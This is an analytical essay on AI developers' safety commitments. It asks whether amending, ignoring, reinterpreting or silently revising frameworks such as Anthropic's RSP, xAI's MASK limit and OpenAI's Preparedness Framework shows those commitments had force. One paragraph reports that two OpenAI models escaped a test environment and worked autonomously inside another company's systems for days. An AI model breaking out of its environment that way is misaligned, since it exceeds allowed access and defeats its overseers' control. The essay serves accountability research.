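With the figures in the top row, an amendment is strong evidence that the commitment was binding. Those figures might suit a developer that few people are watching and that has no particular reason to amend a clause it ignores. The middle row, where an amendment provides almost no such evidence, might suit a developer that revises its framework every few months and likes the text to match its practice.

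In the bottom row, an open amendment is evidence that the clause lacked force. This can happen because force makes a developer not only more likely to amend a clause than to ignore it, but also more likely to comply, and a developer that complies has no need to amend. Meanwhile, a developer facing hostile critics may amend a clause it never meant to keep, so that it can't be accused of breach. If that motive is common enough, developers will amend clauses without force more often than clauses with it.

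All the disagreement in the table concerns the second column, the chance that a developer would openly amend a clause that did not bind it. Honesty, routine revision, new statutes, nervous investors and the wish to avoid an accusation of breach all raise that chance. Evidence that an amendment was burdensome lowers it, but only if these reasons would not have justified the burden.

The last column shows an unwelcome consequence of the argument. If an amendment is evidence that a clause has force, the absence of an amendment must be evidence that it doesn't. On the figures in the top row, a reader who learns only that a developer has never loosened a clause should lower the probability that the clause matters from 50% to 36%. Few people would say this about a developer with a strict and stable framework. They would reasonably want to know whether the developer had been following the clause,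 so an amendment is only part of the evidence.

The reader's initial credence also matters. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, says he never had the faintest credence in the RSP. A reader who began at 1% and accepted the figures most favourable to the argument would end up at just under 5%. Persuading such a reader would take many amendments, and amendments to the same document by the same company are not independent evidence.

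### Separating lasting force from temporary force

Treating "force" as a single category ignores how durable it was, so it is better to compare three hypotheses: the clause had no force, it had force until it became burdensome, or it had durable force. Suppose, again for illustration, that the three are equally likely at first and that the chances of an open amendment under them are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

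| Hypothesis | Before | P(open amendment) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force | 33.3% | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Force until it became expensive | 33.3% | 0.6 | 75% |
| Durable | 33.3% | 0.1 | 12.5% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, each figure in the last column is the hypothesis's chance of an amendment divided by the sum of those chances, 0.8. The chance for a durable clause is above zero because a developer that would have accepted a large sacrifice might still loosen a clause for another reason, such as a mistake in the original.

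The amendment raises the probability that the clause had some force from 67% to 87.5%, so the argument from amendment is right on that point. But it also lowers the probability that the clause was durable from 33% to 12.5%. Anyone who was relying on the clause to stop a dangerous release has learned that it probably would not have stopped one.

The fall in durability is also the more secure of the two results, because it holds whatever chance one gives to an amendment under "no force", as long as the other two figures stay at 0.6 and 0.1. The no-force hypothesis loses ground only if that chance is below 0.35, and gains ground if it is above. Anyone who thinks developers often amend empty clauses to protect themselves or to be honest could easily put the chance at 0.35 or higher.

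Yudkowsky has also said that, with one exception he can recall, AI companies go back on every promise of an expensive safety measure when they would have to pay for it. Even if he is right, the developer breaks the promise both when a clause never had any force and when it had force until it became expensive. These cases differ in whether the clause affected what the developer did earlier. Karnofsky, for example, has a strong impression that the RSP is why Anthropic gave priority to resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. If Karnofsky is right, the policy had some force before the amendment, and its effect on Anthropic's priorities is more direct evidence of that force than the amendment is.

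### Amended rather than ignored, or rather than kept

Defenders and critics of a developer often reach opposite verdicts on the same amendment because they compare it with different things. Suppose a clause has become inconvenient, and each possible response has some probability under each hypothesis. The row for open amendment repeats the figures used above, and the figures in the other rows are also only illustrative.

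| Response | No force | Force until it became expensive | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Amends openly | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ignores, reinterprets or silently changes the clause | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On these figures, a reader who already knows that the developer will not comply should put the chance of no force at 47%, of temporary force at 42% and of durability at 11%. Learning that the developer has amended openly should then reassure this reader, because the chance of no force drops to 12.5% and the chance of durability rises slightly to 12.5%.

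Another reader assumes that a respectable company wouldn't ignore or evade its own policy, so it will either comply or amend. This reader starts with an 11% chance that the policy has no force, a 42% chance that its force is temporary and a 47% chance that it is durable. The same news disappoints this reader, because the chance of durability drops to 12.5% and the chance of no force rises a little. Both readers end up with the same beliefs, but one feels that the developer has turned out better than expected and the other that it has turned out worse, because they started with different assumptions.

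Mowshowitz is like the first reader when he thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, "given that Anthropic was not going to keep its promises". Ó hÉigeartaigh is like the second, since he thinks the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Thomas makes both comparisons. He believes Anthropic abides by its published policies and people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't, but he concedes its record looks quite bad if one counts everything people took to be a permanent promise.

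Comparing amendment with ignoring is informative only if the developer could realistically have ignored the clause. Williams and Freund describe three options that Anthropic had in February 2026: keep the commitment and pause if necessary, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third on policy grounds, but their list does not include ignoring the commitment. If close scrutiny had made ignoring it unrealistic, a developer whose clause had no force would have had to do something else, most obviously amend it. Changing the "no force" column to 0.1 for complying, 0.7 for amending and 0.2 for ignoring raises the probability of no force after an amendment from 12.5% to 50%.

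Compliance is also an imperfect test, because it is good evidence of durability only when the developer would clearly have preferred to do something else. A commenter under Karnofsky's post expects that AI companies would pause only where they would have wanted to anyway, for the reasons that led them to write the policy. If so, a company could pause under a clause that added nothing to its existing intentions.

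The appropriate comparison depends on what a reader wanted the clause for. Someone who uses a framework to learn a developer's current plans needs only that the developer amend the text before departing from it. Someone who wants the framework to influence other developers needs more. Another commenter compares the promise to pause with nuclear deterrence, which works only if each side expects the other to retaliate even when retaliating would no longer do any good. A promise that its author will withdraw once keeping it looks unwise cannot influence other developers in this way, even if the author withdraws it openly.

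Another commenter gives the example of a website whose privacy policy promises never to send users' private messages to third parties. A week after pointing a worried user to this promise, the site uses its right to change the policy and sends all the messages to third parties. The user, who wanted to know whether the messages would stay private, is no better off than if the site had ignored the policy.

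## Commitments that were ignored, reinterpreted or silently changed

The argument from amendment depends on the assumption that a developer would ignore a clause it did not take seriously. AI developers do sometimes ignore their own clauses, but they can also avoid a clause less visibly, by reading it so that it doesn't apply or by changing it without telling anyone.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, uses a similar grouping for the failures it has found. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes companies evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. She accuses OpenAI and Google of evasion, xAI of ignoring its rules, and Anthropic of changing its own when it removed its pause commitment. Gallagher collected only failures, so her cases show that each kind happens but not how often developers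 comply. Her grouping also doesn't separate announced changes from unannounced ones, a distinction that matters a great deal to the argument from amendment.

### The limit xAI did not apply

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework that set an unusually definite condition for deploying a model. The model's dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that compares answers to neutral questions with answers given under pressure to lie. The condition had no exception for particular types of model.

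Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, the share of questions on which the model had a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it. xAI released the model anyway. The company wrote that the result raised no serious concerns for now, because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that its safety training might explain part of the score, since it had taught the model to answer any query that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

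This is a reason not to worry about the score, but it doesn't interpret the clause. xAI never mentions the 50% limit in the model card, so it did not argue there that the limit covered only general assistants. It also acknowledged there that people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave that as its reason for running the tests. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with agents than with chatbots. Coding agents, after all, edit files and run programs.

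The case fits the argument from amendment well. The limit did not stop this release, and xAI did not amend the text. A single line could have exempted coding models, but xAI apparently didn't think even that was worth adding.

It is harder to say whether the limit had any force later. Gallagher reports that xAI went on to release Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Staff may have worked to make the model more honest because of the clause, but they might also have trained it to do well on the test, or been lucky. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. xAI's clause did not specify which setting counted.

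Some critics saw little value in the clause. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. People who believe that have little reason to defend the limit, which probably made it easier to ignore.

In June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the limit with general "risk acceptance criteria" that contain no number, and published no explanation. xAI had released a model well over the limit ten months earlier, so someone who noticed only the deletion might wrongly infer that it was escaping a constraint. So developers sometimes revise clauses they have already ignored, if only as part of a wider rewrite.

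### Promises to the White House

Companies have also failed to fulfill commitments whose text they could not edit themselves. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

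The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero, Meta and Nvidia among them. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because no company got full marks and five companies with partial marks could not have raised the average above 21%.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. It does not show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and some signatories develop few models of their own, so they may have had few weights to protect. High scores can mislead too, since many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced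 any.

The study is therefore good evidence that many companies never showed they had kept their promises, but much weaker evidence that they broke them. It does support the premise that a company can leave a commitment in place and break it without consequences. A company that did nothing about weight security faced no inspection, so it had no reason to withdraw from the commitment or ask for different wording.

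### Reading a clause so that it does not apply

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

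OpenAI had already addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards when used inside the company. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI promised to clarify this in future versions.

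OpenAI told Nolan that, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, the model had not shown such autonomy. The company could also reasonably claim to have been cautious, since it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold and applied the classification because it could not rule this out.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the text ambiguous and thought OpenAI should admit it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project disputed the facts as well, pointing out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

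OpenAI conceded that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. In the same system card, it reported that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The testers included human experts, so this doesn't prove that the model could work alone, but it makes OpenAI's confidence less convincing.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it originally meant, the timing counts against it, because the company published its reading in the document announcing the first model whose release depended on it. The same note would have looked much more like an ordinary clarification if OpenAI had published it a year earlier.

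The reinterpretation led to press coverage and an accusation that OpenAI had broken the law. But OpenAI made it in one paragraph of a long technical document, and did not have to publish a new version of its framework with a visibly weaker clause. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, reportedly working on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the Midas Project's founder argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident. In August, the company was still preparing the next version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

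If OpenAI openly amends the framework to include its narrower reading, the amendment will come after the release it excuses. It would be poor evidence that OpenAI had felt bound by the old wording, since on the critics' reading the company had already violated it.

Google's case depends more on facts than on wording. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a jump this large appears to meet that condition. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing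 evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google said that it had also run extra safety evaluations and that these supported the decision to launch.

Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. That is plausible but unproven. Google's two replies are also hard to reconcile, because it is not obvious why the company would run more evaluations if the old ones were enough. But if it did run more, it may have complied with the clause. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing its evaluation results, so failing to publish them would not be a breach.

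Both companies could defend themselves without revising their frameworks, and no independent body could settle either dispute before the release. A developer has similar room for interpretation at an earlier stage, when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that the old RSP created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not think the company gave in, but outsiders would have had trouble telling if it had.

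### Changes that readers have to find for themselves

A developer that does change the text can still avoid most criticism if few people notice. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that the companies had weakened several clauses without clearly justifying the changes. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, but later wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would review safety decisions, but later referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues contrast these changes with version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic explained at length. They also caution that a company can weaken its public text without changing what it does internally.

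*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how common such changes are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the developers' published changelogs, redlines and announcements about their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. From their frameworks he chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and followed each commitment from the older text to the newer, which gave him 710 commitments to classify.

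A commitment, for this purpose, is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so a sentence with "may" counts as well as one with "must". A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a given result

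Rewording a commitment without changing its strength doesn't count as a material change. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Developers often announced changes only partly. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would learn that the schedule had changed but not that it had become slower. Zhu therefore reports both a strict rate of silent changes, which includes partly announced ones, and a lenient rate, which includes only changes that the developer's account did not point to at all.

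xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left it out of both rates. Across the other eight pairs of versions, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%:

| Type of change | Number | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 (70%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) | 16 (30%) |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 (62%) | 41 (27%) |
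| All material changes | 392 | 252 (64%) | 118 (30%) |

About half of the changes counted in the 64% figure were partly announced, so it does not mean that developers hid nearly two-thirds of their changes. But the rates leave out xAI, which publishes no account of its changes and so has identified none of them. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

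Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to commitments in the older text loosened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, which that figure leaves out. With those included, a little under half of all material changes were loosenings.

On the strict standard, developers were less open about loosening a commitment than about strengthening one, and this was true within seven of the eight pairs. The gap nearly disappeared on the lenient standard, where the rates were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make the direction clear when a commitment had become weaker. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

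Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual clauses, although this alone would not explain why loosenings are less visible than strengthenings. Some developers also disclose loosenings openly. Meta, for example, stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

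The largest revision in the study is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its RSP. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. Anthropic's accounts of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained the removal of its pause commitment in detail, but they did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to maintain a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

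Anthropic silently weakened its best-known commitment before it openly removed it. In the first version of its policy, it made a general commitment to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The loosening was only partial, because a more specific promise to pause training survived until 2026.

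The main reason for caution about these numbers is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. He wrote the rules, used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding, and then reviewed the disputed cases himself. His checks also relied on Claude models. Their codes closely matched his on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less closely on whether a developer had announced a change. When the options were announced, partly announced and silent, agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

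The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how he divided the text, because splitting one commitment into three can turn one silent change into three. When he counted by section of the document instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. He made no comparison with other industries, so the study can't show whether AI developers are unusually secretive. It does show that silent change is common, but probably can't establish the exact rate.

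### Why cheaper options weaken the argument

The xAI case supports the argument from amendment because it shows that a company can ignore a clause, at least if it does not mind the criticism.

Most developers that find a clause inconvenient can do more than ignore it or amend it openly, though the argument usually considers only those two options. They can also announce a reading of the clause that suits them, or soften it in a revision that mentions only "refinements". Either would probably harm the developer much less than a public retreat, and both are available whether or not the clause had force. A company might follow a clause for two years, find it too burdensome and quietly reword it. It would then be wrong to infer from the lack of an open amendment that the clause had never mattered.

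Silent changes also limit how many amendments the argument can cover. Much of the burden of making an amendment is public criticism, and people can't criticize a change they haven't noticed. Of the 230 loosenings in Zhu's data, including xAI's, developers clearly announced only 57, or 25%. Including those they partly announced brings the share to 55%. For the rest, the developer may have used some staff time, but it risked little criticism unless someone compared the two versions line by line.

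An open amendment is stronger evidence that a commitment was binding if the developer passed up easier options, such as changing the text silently. With a famous clause, the developer often doesn't have those options, because journalists and critics will notice any change. Anthropic could drop its list of further capabilities without comment, but it could hardly have deleted the promise to pause without anyone noticing. An open amendment may therefore reveal more about how closely people were watching the clause than about whether it was binding.

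Suppose, for example, that half of all clauses are prominent and half are obscure, and that 60% of the prominent ones have force but only 20% of the obscure ones do. Suppose also that a developer has a 50% chance of openly amending a prominent clause and a 5% chance of openly amending an obscure one, whether or not the clause has force. Someone who learns only that a clause was openly amended should raise their estimate of the probability that it had force from 40% to 56%, because the clause was probably prominent. Someone who already knew it was prominent should keep their estimate at 60%.

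Real developers may well be more likely to amend a prominent clause openly if it has force, and if so, an open amendment is still some evidence that the clause had force. But the example suggests paying more attention to open changes in obscure clauses, which the developer could have changed silently. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 of the RSP comes close to such a case. Zhu found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1, and the redline marks all of them, including two that Anthropic's written summaries did not fully announce. But Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, so this is better evidence that the company keeps good records than that either clause had force.

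## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the RSP is the strongest example for the argument that formally revising a commitment in public shows it was binding. Anthropic worked on the revision for a year, publicly explained its main change and endured a good deal of bad press. Unusually, an insider has also described how the old text affected the company internally, so the amendment is not the only evidence.

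### The old promise and the new policy

The old policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules. The company weakened the pause commitment in 2024, but part of it remained until version 3.0 of the policy.

Version 3.0 splits the old requirements into things Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and things it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list contains most of the demanding items, such as security good enough to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic writes of this list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The ASL-3 safeguards are on the first list. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic therefore weakened its promises about future models without lowering any protection it already had.

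Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

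Anthropic also kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The table compares these promises with version 2, under which Anthropic had to meet its own safeguard requirements unless an escape clause applied.

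| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, on conditions | No duty to delay |
| All relevant rivals can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | Must meet its own required safeguards | Must match or exceed its rivals' safeguards, and delay if necessary |
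| No rival will soon have such a model | Must meet its own required safeguards | Must delay until it has a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| Too little to tell | Must meet its own required safeguards | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most because Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under version 2, the strict requirements stayed in place when Anthropic was uncertain about its rivals, but version 3.0 leaves it free to continue in that case. In a close race, a developer will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up, so the promise to delay when in the lead may seldom apply. Anthropic has kept this appendix in version 3.4 of the policy.

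### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also cites three difficulties in its announcement. Its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth. And the higher safety levels might require things no company can do alone. For example, RAND, a research organisation, considers its own top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

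These reasons better explain why Anthropic wanted to drop the promise than why it did so when it did. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy, already discussed the danger that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky also says he had known for some time that the prospects for regulation were poor. He mainly presents the revision as a way to fix design flaws.

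The Pentagon's pressure campaign probably explains little of the change, although the headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* places the change in the wake of that campaign. Anthropic had begun work on the revision long before, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and gave up the contract.

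Chris Painter, the director of METR, told TIME he thought Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Engadget quotes him as liking the emphasis on transparent reporting but worrying about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The worry is reasonable, although the old thresholds were not providing a clear alarm either.

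### Karnofsky's evidence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He began spending much of his time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He says the old policy changed what people at Anthropic did, though not always for the better.

Karnofsky's best example is resistance to jailbreaks. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make it hard to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached its current level of robustness without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because of pressure from the policy.

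Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed other teams to fit them into products, handle complaints about false alarms, judge customers' requests for exemptions and check that partners selling the models followed the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect it. Karnofsky has little doubt that the policy led to all this effort, though he is unsure whether the result justified it.

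His evidence on security is more mixed. He thinks the policy led Anthropic to build security capacity faster and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. But he worries that this focus drew attention away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic settled the question by narrowing the text in May 2025.

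The next safety level, ASL-4, had much less effect on the work. Its goals seemed so daunting and abstract that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic could either pursue long shots that would probably waste resources or make ordinary, gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Yet the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Announcing that a model had done so could have forced Anthropic to pause, so Karnofsky felt pressure to find that its models lacked the capabilities.

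These pieces of evidence bear on different senses of "binding":

| Evidence | Sense of "binding" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Work on resisting jailbreaks | Shaping work inside the company | Strong support, if Karnofsky is right about what would have happened otherwise |
| Work on ASL-3 security | Shaping work inside the company | Fairly strong support, though some of the work may have been misdirected |
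| Lack of urgency about ASL-4 | Shaping work inside the company | Evidence against, for the higher safety levels |
| Pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities | Costly to keep | Strong support |
| The same pressure | In force until amended | Fairly strong support |
| A year spent on the revision | In force until amended | Some support |
| Removal of the promise before it had stopped a model | Durable | Evidence against |

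None of this suggests that the old policy was legally enforceable.

The pressure over capability findings suggests that some people at Anthropic expected consequences if a model was found to have crossed a threshold, whether a pause or a public dispute about the lack of one. If everyone had expected the company to ignore its policy, such a finding would have been much less alarming. But the same pressure made the policy less useful as a safety measure, because it gave the company a reason to misjudge its own models.

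He is not a neutral source, because he led the revision, works for the company and helped invent this kind of policy. The successes he cites support continuing to have an RSP, while his complaints support replacing the old one. The admission about pressure deserves more weight than the rest, since it is embarrassing for a company that asks the public to trust its risk assessments. Anthropic also credits the policy with its work on classifiers, but that is not independent confirmation. Anthropic reports that some other companies have built similar defences, so it might eventually have built its own without the policy.

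Even if the RSP caused the work, the promise to pause may not have been the reason. Karnofsky says the old policy did not make people sacrifice all other objectives for its safety goals, and he doesn't wish it had. He thinks most of its influence came from staff knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it, so anyone who endangered the goal would meet resistance. By his account, embarrassment and annoyed managers provide much of the pressure that the threat of a pause did.

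The Roadmap provides a small test of this view. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, and no pause depended on the result. Anthropic reports that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April.

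This is some evidence that a public goal can motivate work without a threat to enforce it. But Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could achieve, and it judged its own success. A promise to pause is most useful when a company can't meet a safety goal in time, or no longer wants to, and the Roadmap's early success is weak evidence of what would happen in either case.

### Why Anthropic did not rely on its escape clause

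Under version 2, a broadened escape clause would have let Anthropic avoid a pause if a rival crossed Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. If it used the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

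The idea of an escape clause is as old as these policies. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer using one should tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky recommended escape clauses again in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which supports his statement that he never saw these policies as promises to slow down unilaterally.

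Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher safety levels, so in February 2026 it was not yet facing a requirement it couldn't meet. It could have kept the old text and saved the escape clause for later. Karnofsky concedes that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but gives several reasons against it.

One problem with keeping the old policy was that Anthropic would have had two incompatible plans. The Roadmap set ambitious but achievable goals for teams, while the old policy required them to do whatever would make the risk very low. To avoid confusion, the company would have had to tell everyone that the Roadmap took priority, which would have defeated much of the purpose of keeping the old policy.

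Karnofsky also doubts that using the clause would have caused useful public alarm. He expects that the evidence of danger would probably still have been ambiguous, so nobody would have acted. Other developers would then have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thinks a change at the last moment would have looked worse than an early one, and that the last moment might not have been far away. Meanwhile, the old requirements were distorting the company's work.

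A less favourable reading is that Anthropic avoided an unpleasant announcement. To use the clause, it would have had to point to a reckless competitor and say publicly that AI, including its own, was dangerous, possibly around the time of a product release. By amending early, it could drop the promise while truthfully saying that it did not consider current risks high.

The amendment also gave Anthropic more freedom to cross a threshold first than the clause did, since the clause applied only if a rival had reached the threshold or was about to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was arguably already in the lead, and he objects that it is now willing to cross the thresholds before anyone else. He somewhat overstates this, since version 3.0 includes a promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, but that promise covers far fewer situations than the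 old one did.

Anthropic moved some of the clause's duties into the new policy. If it decides that the risk from the industry is high and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors, its Risk Report must describe them and Anthropic's own efforts to promote regulation. Anthropic must also say so if it believes its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Williams and Freund prefer this to the escape clause, which they think would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. But they doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would provoke as strong a reaction as a broken promise to pause.

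The unused clause slightly strengthens the argument from amendment. If Anthropic had thought it could stretch the clause to cover any inconvenient case, it would have had less reason to rewrite the policy. An even quieter option was to define the requirements for ASL-4 and above, which the old policy left largely undefined, in a way that made compliance easy. Anthropic says it could have done this but thought it would undermine the spirit of the policy. That suggests the company took the text seriously enough not to make it meaningless. However, Zhu, using his strict standard, counted 58 changes in the same revision that the company did not announce.

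### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bound them as Ulysses was bound when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state hackers. Ulysses wanted ropes that would hold even when he begged to be released, so these employees were promising that the policy would last.

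Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he considers obviously unworkable. He would like the company to stop building more powerful models, but not because of the RSP. He still thinks a company that breaks a promise should be held accountable, even when breaking it is sensible. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that if a commitment depends on what others do, its author should say so. The escape clause included this condition, but he thinks it sounded like a provision for emergencies rather than a general condition.

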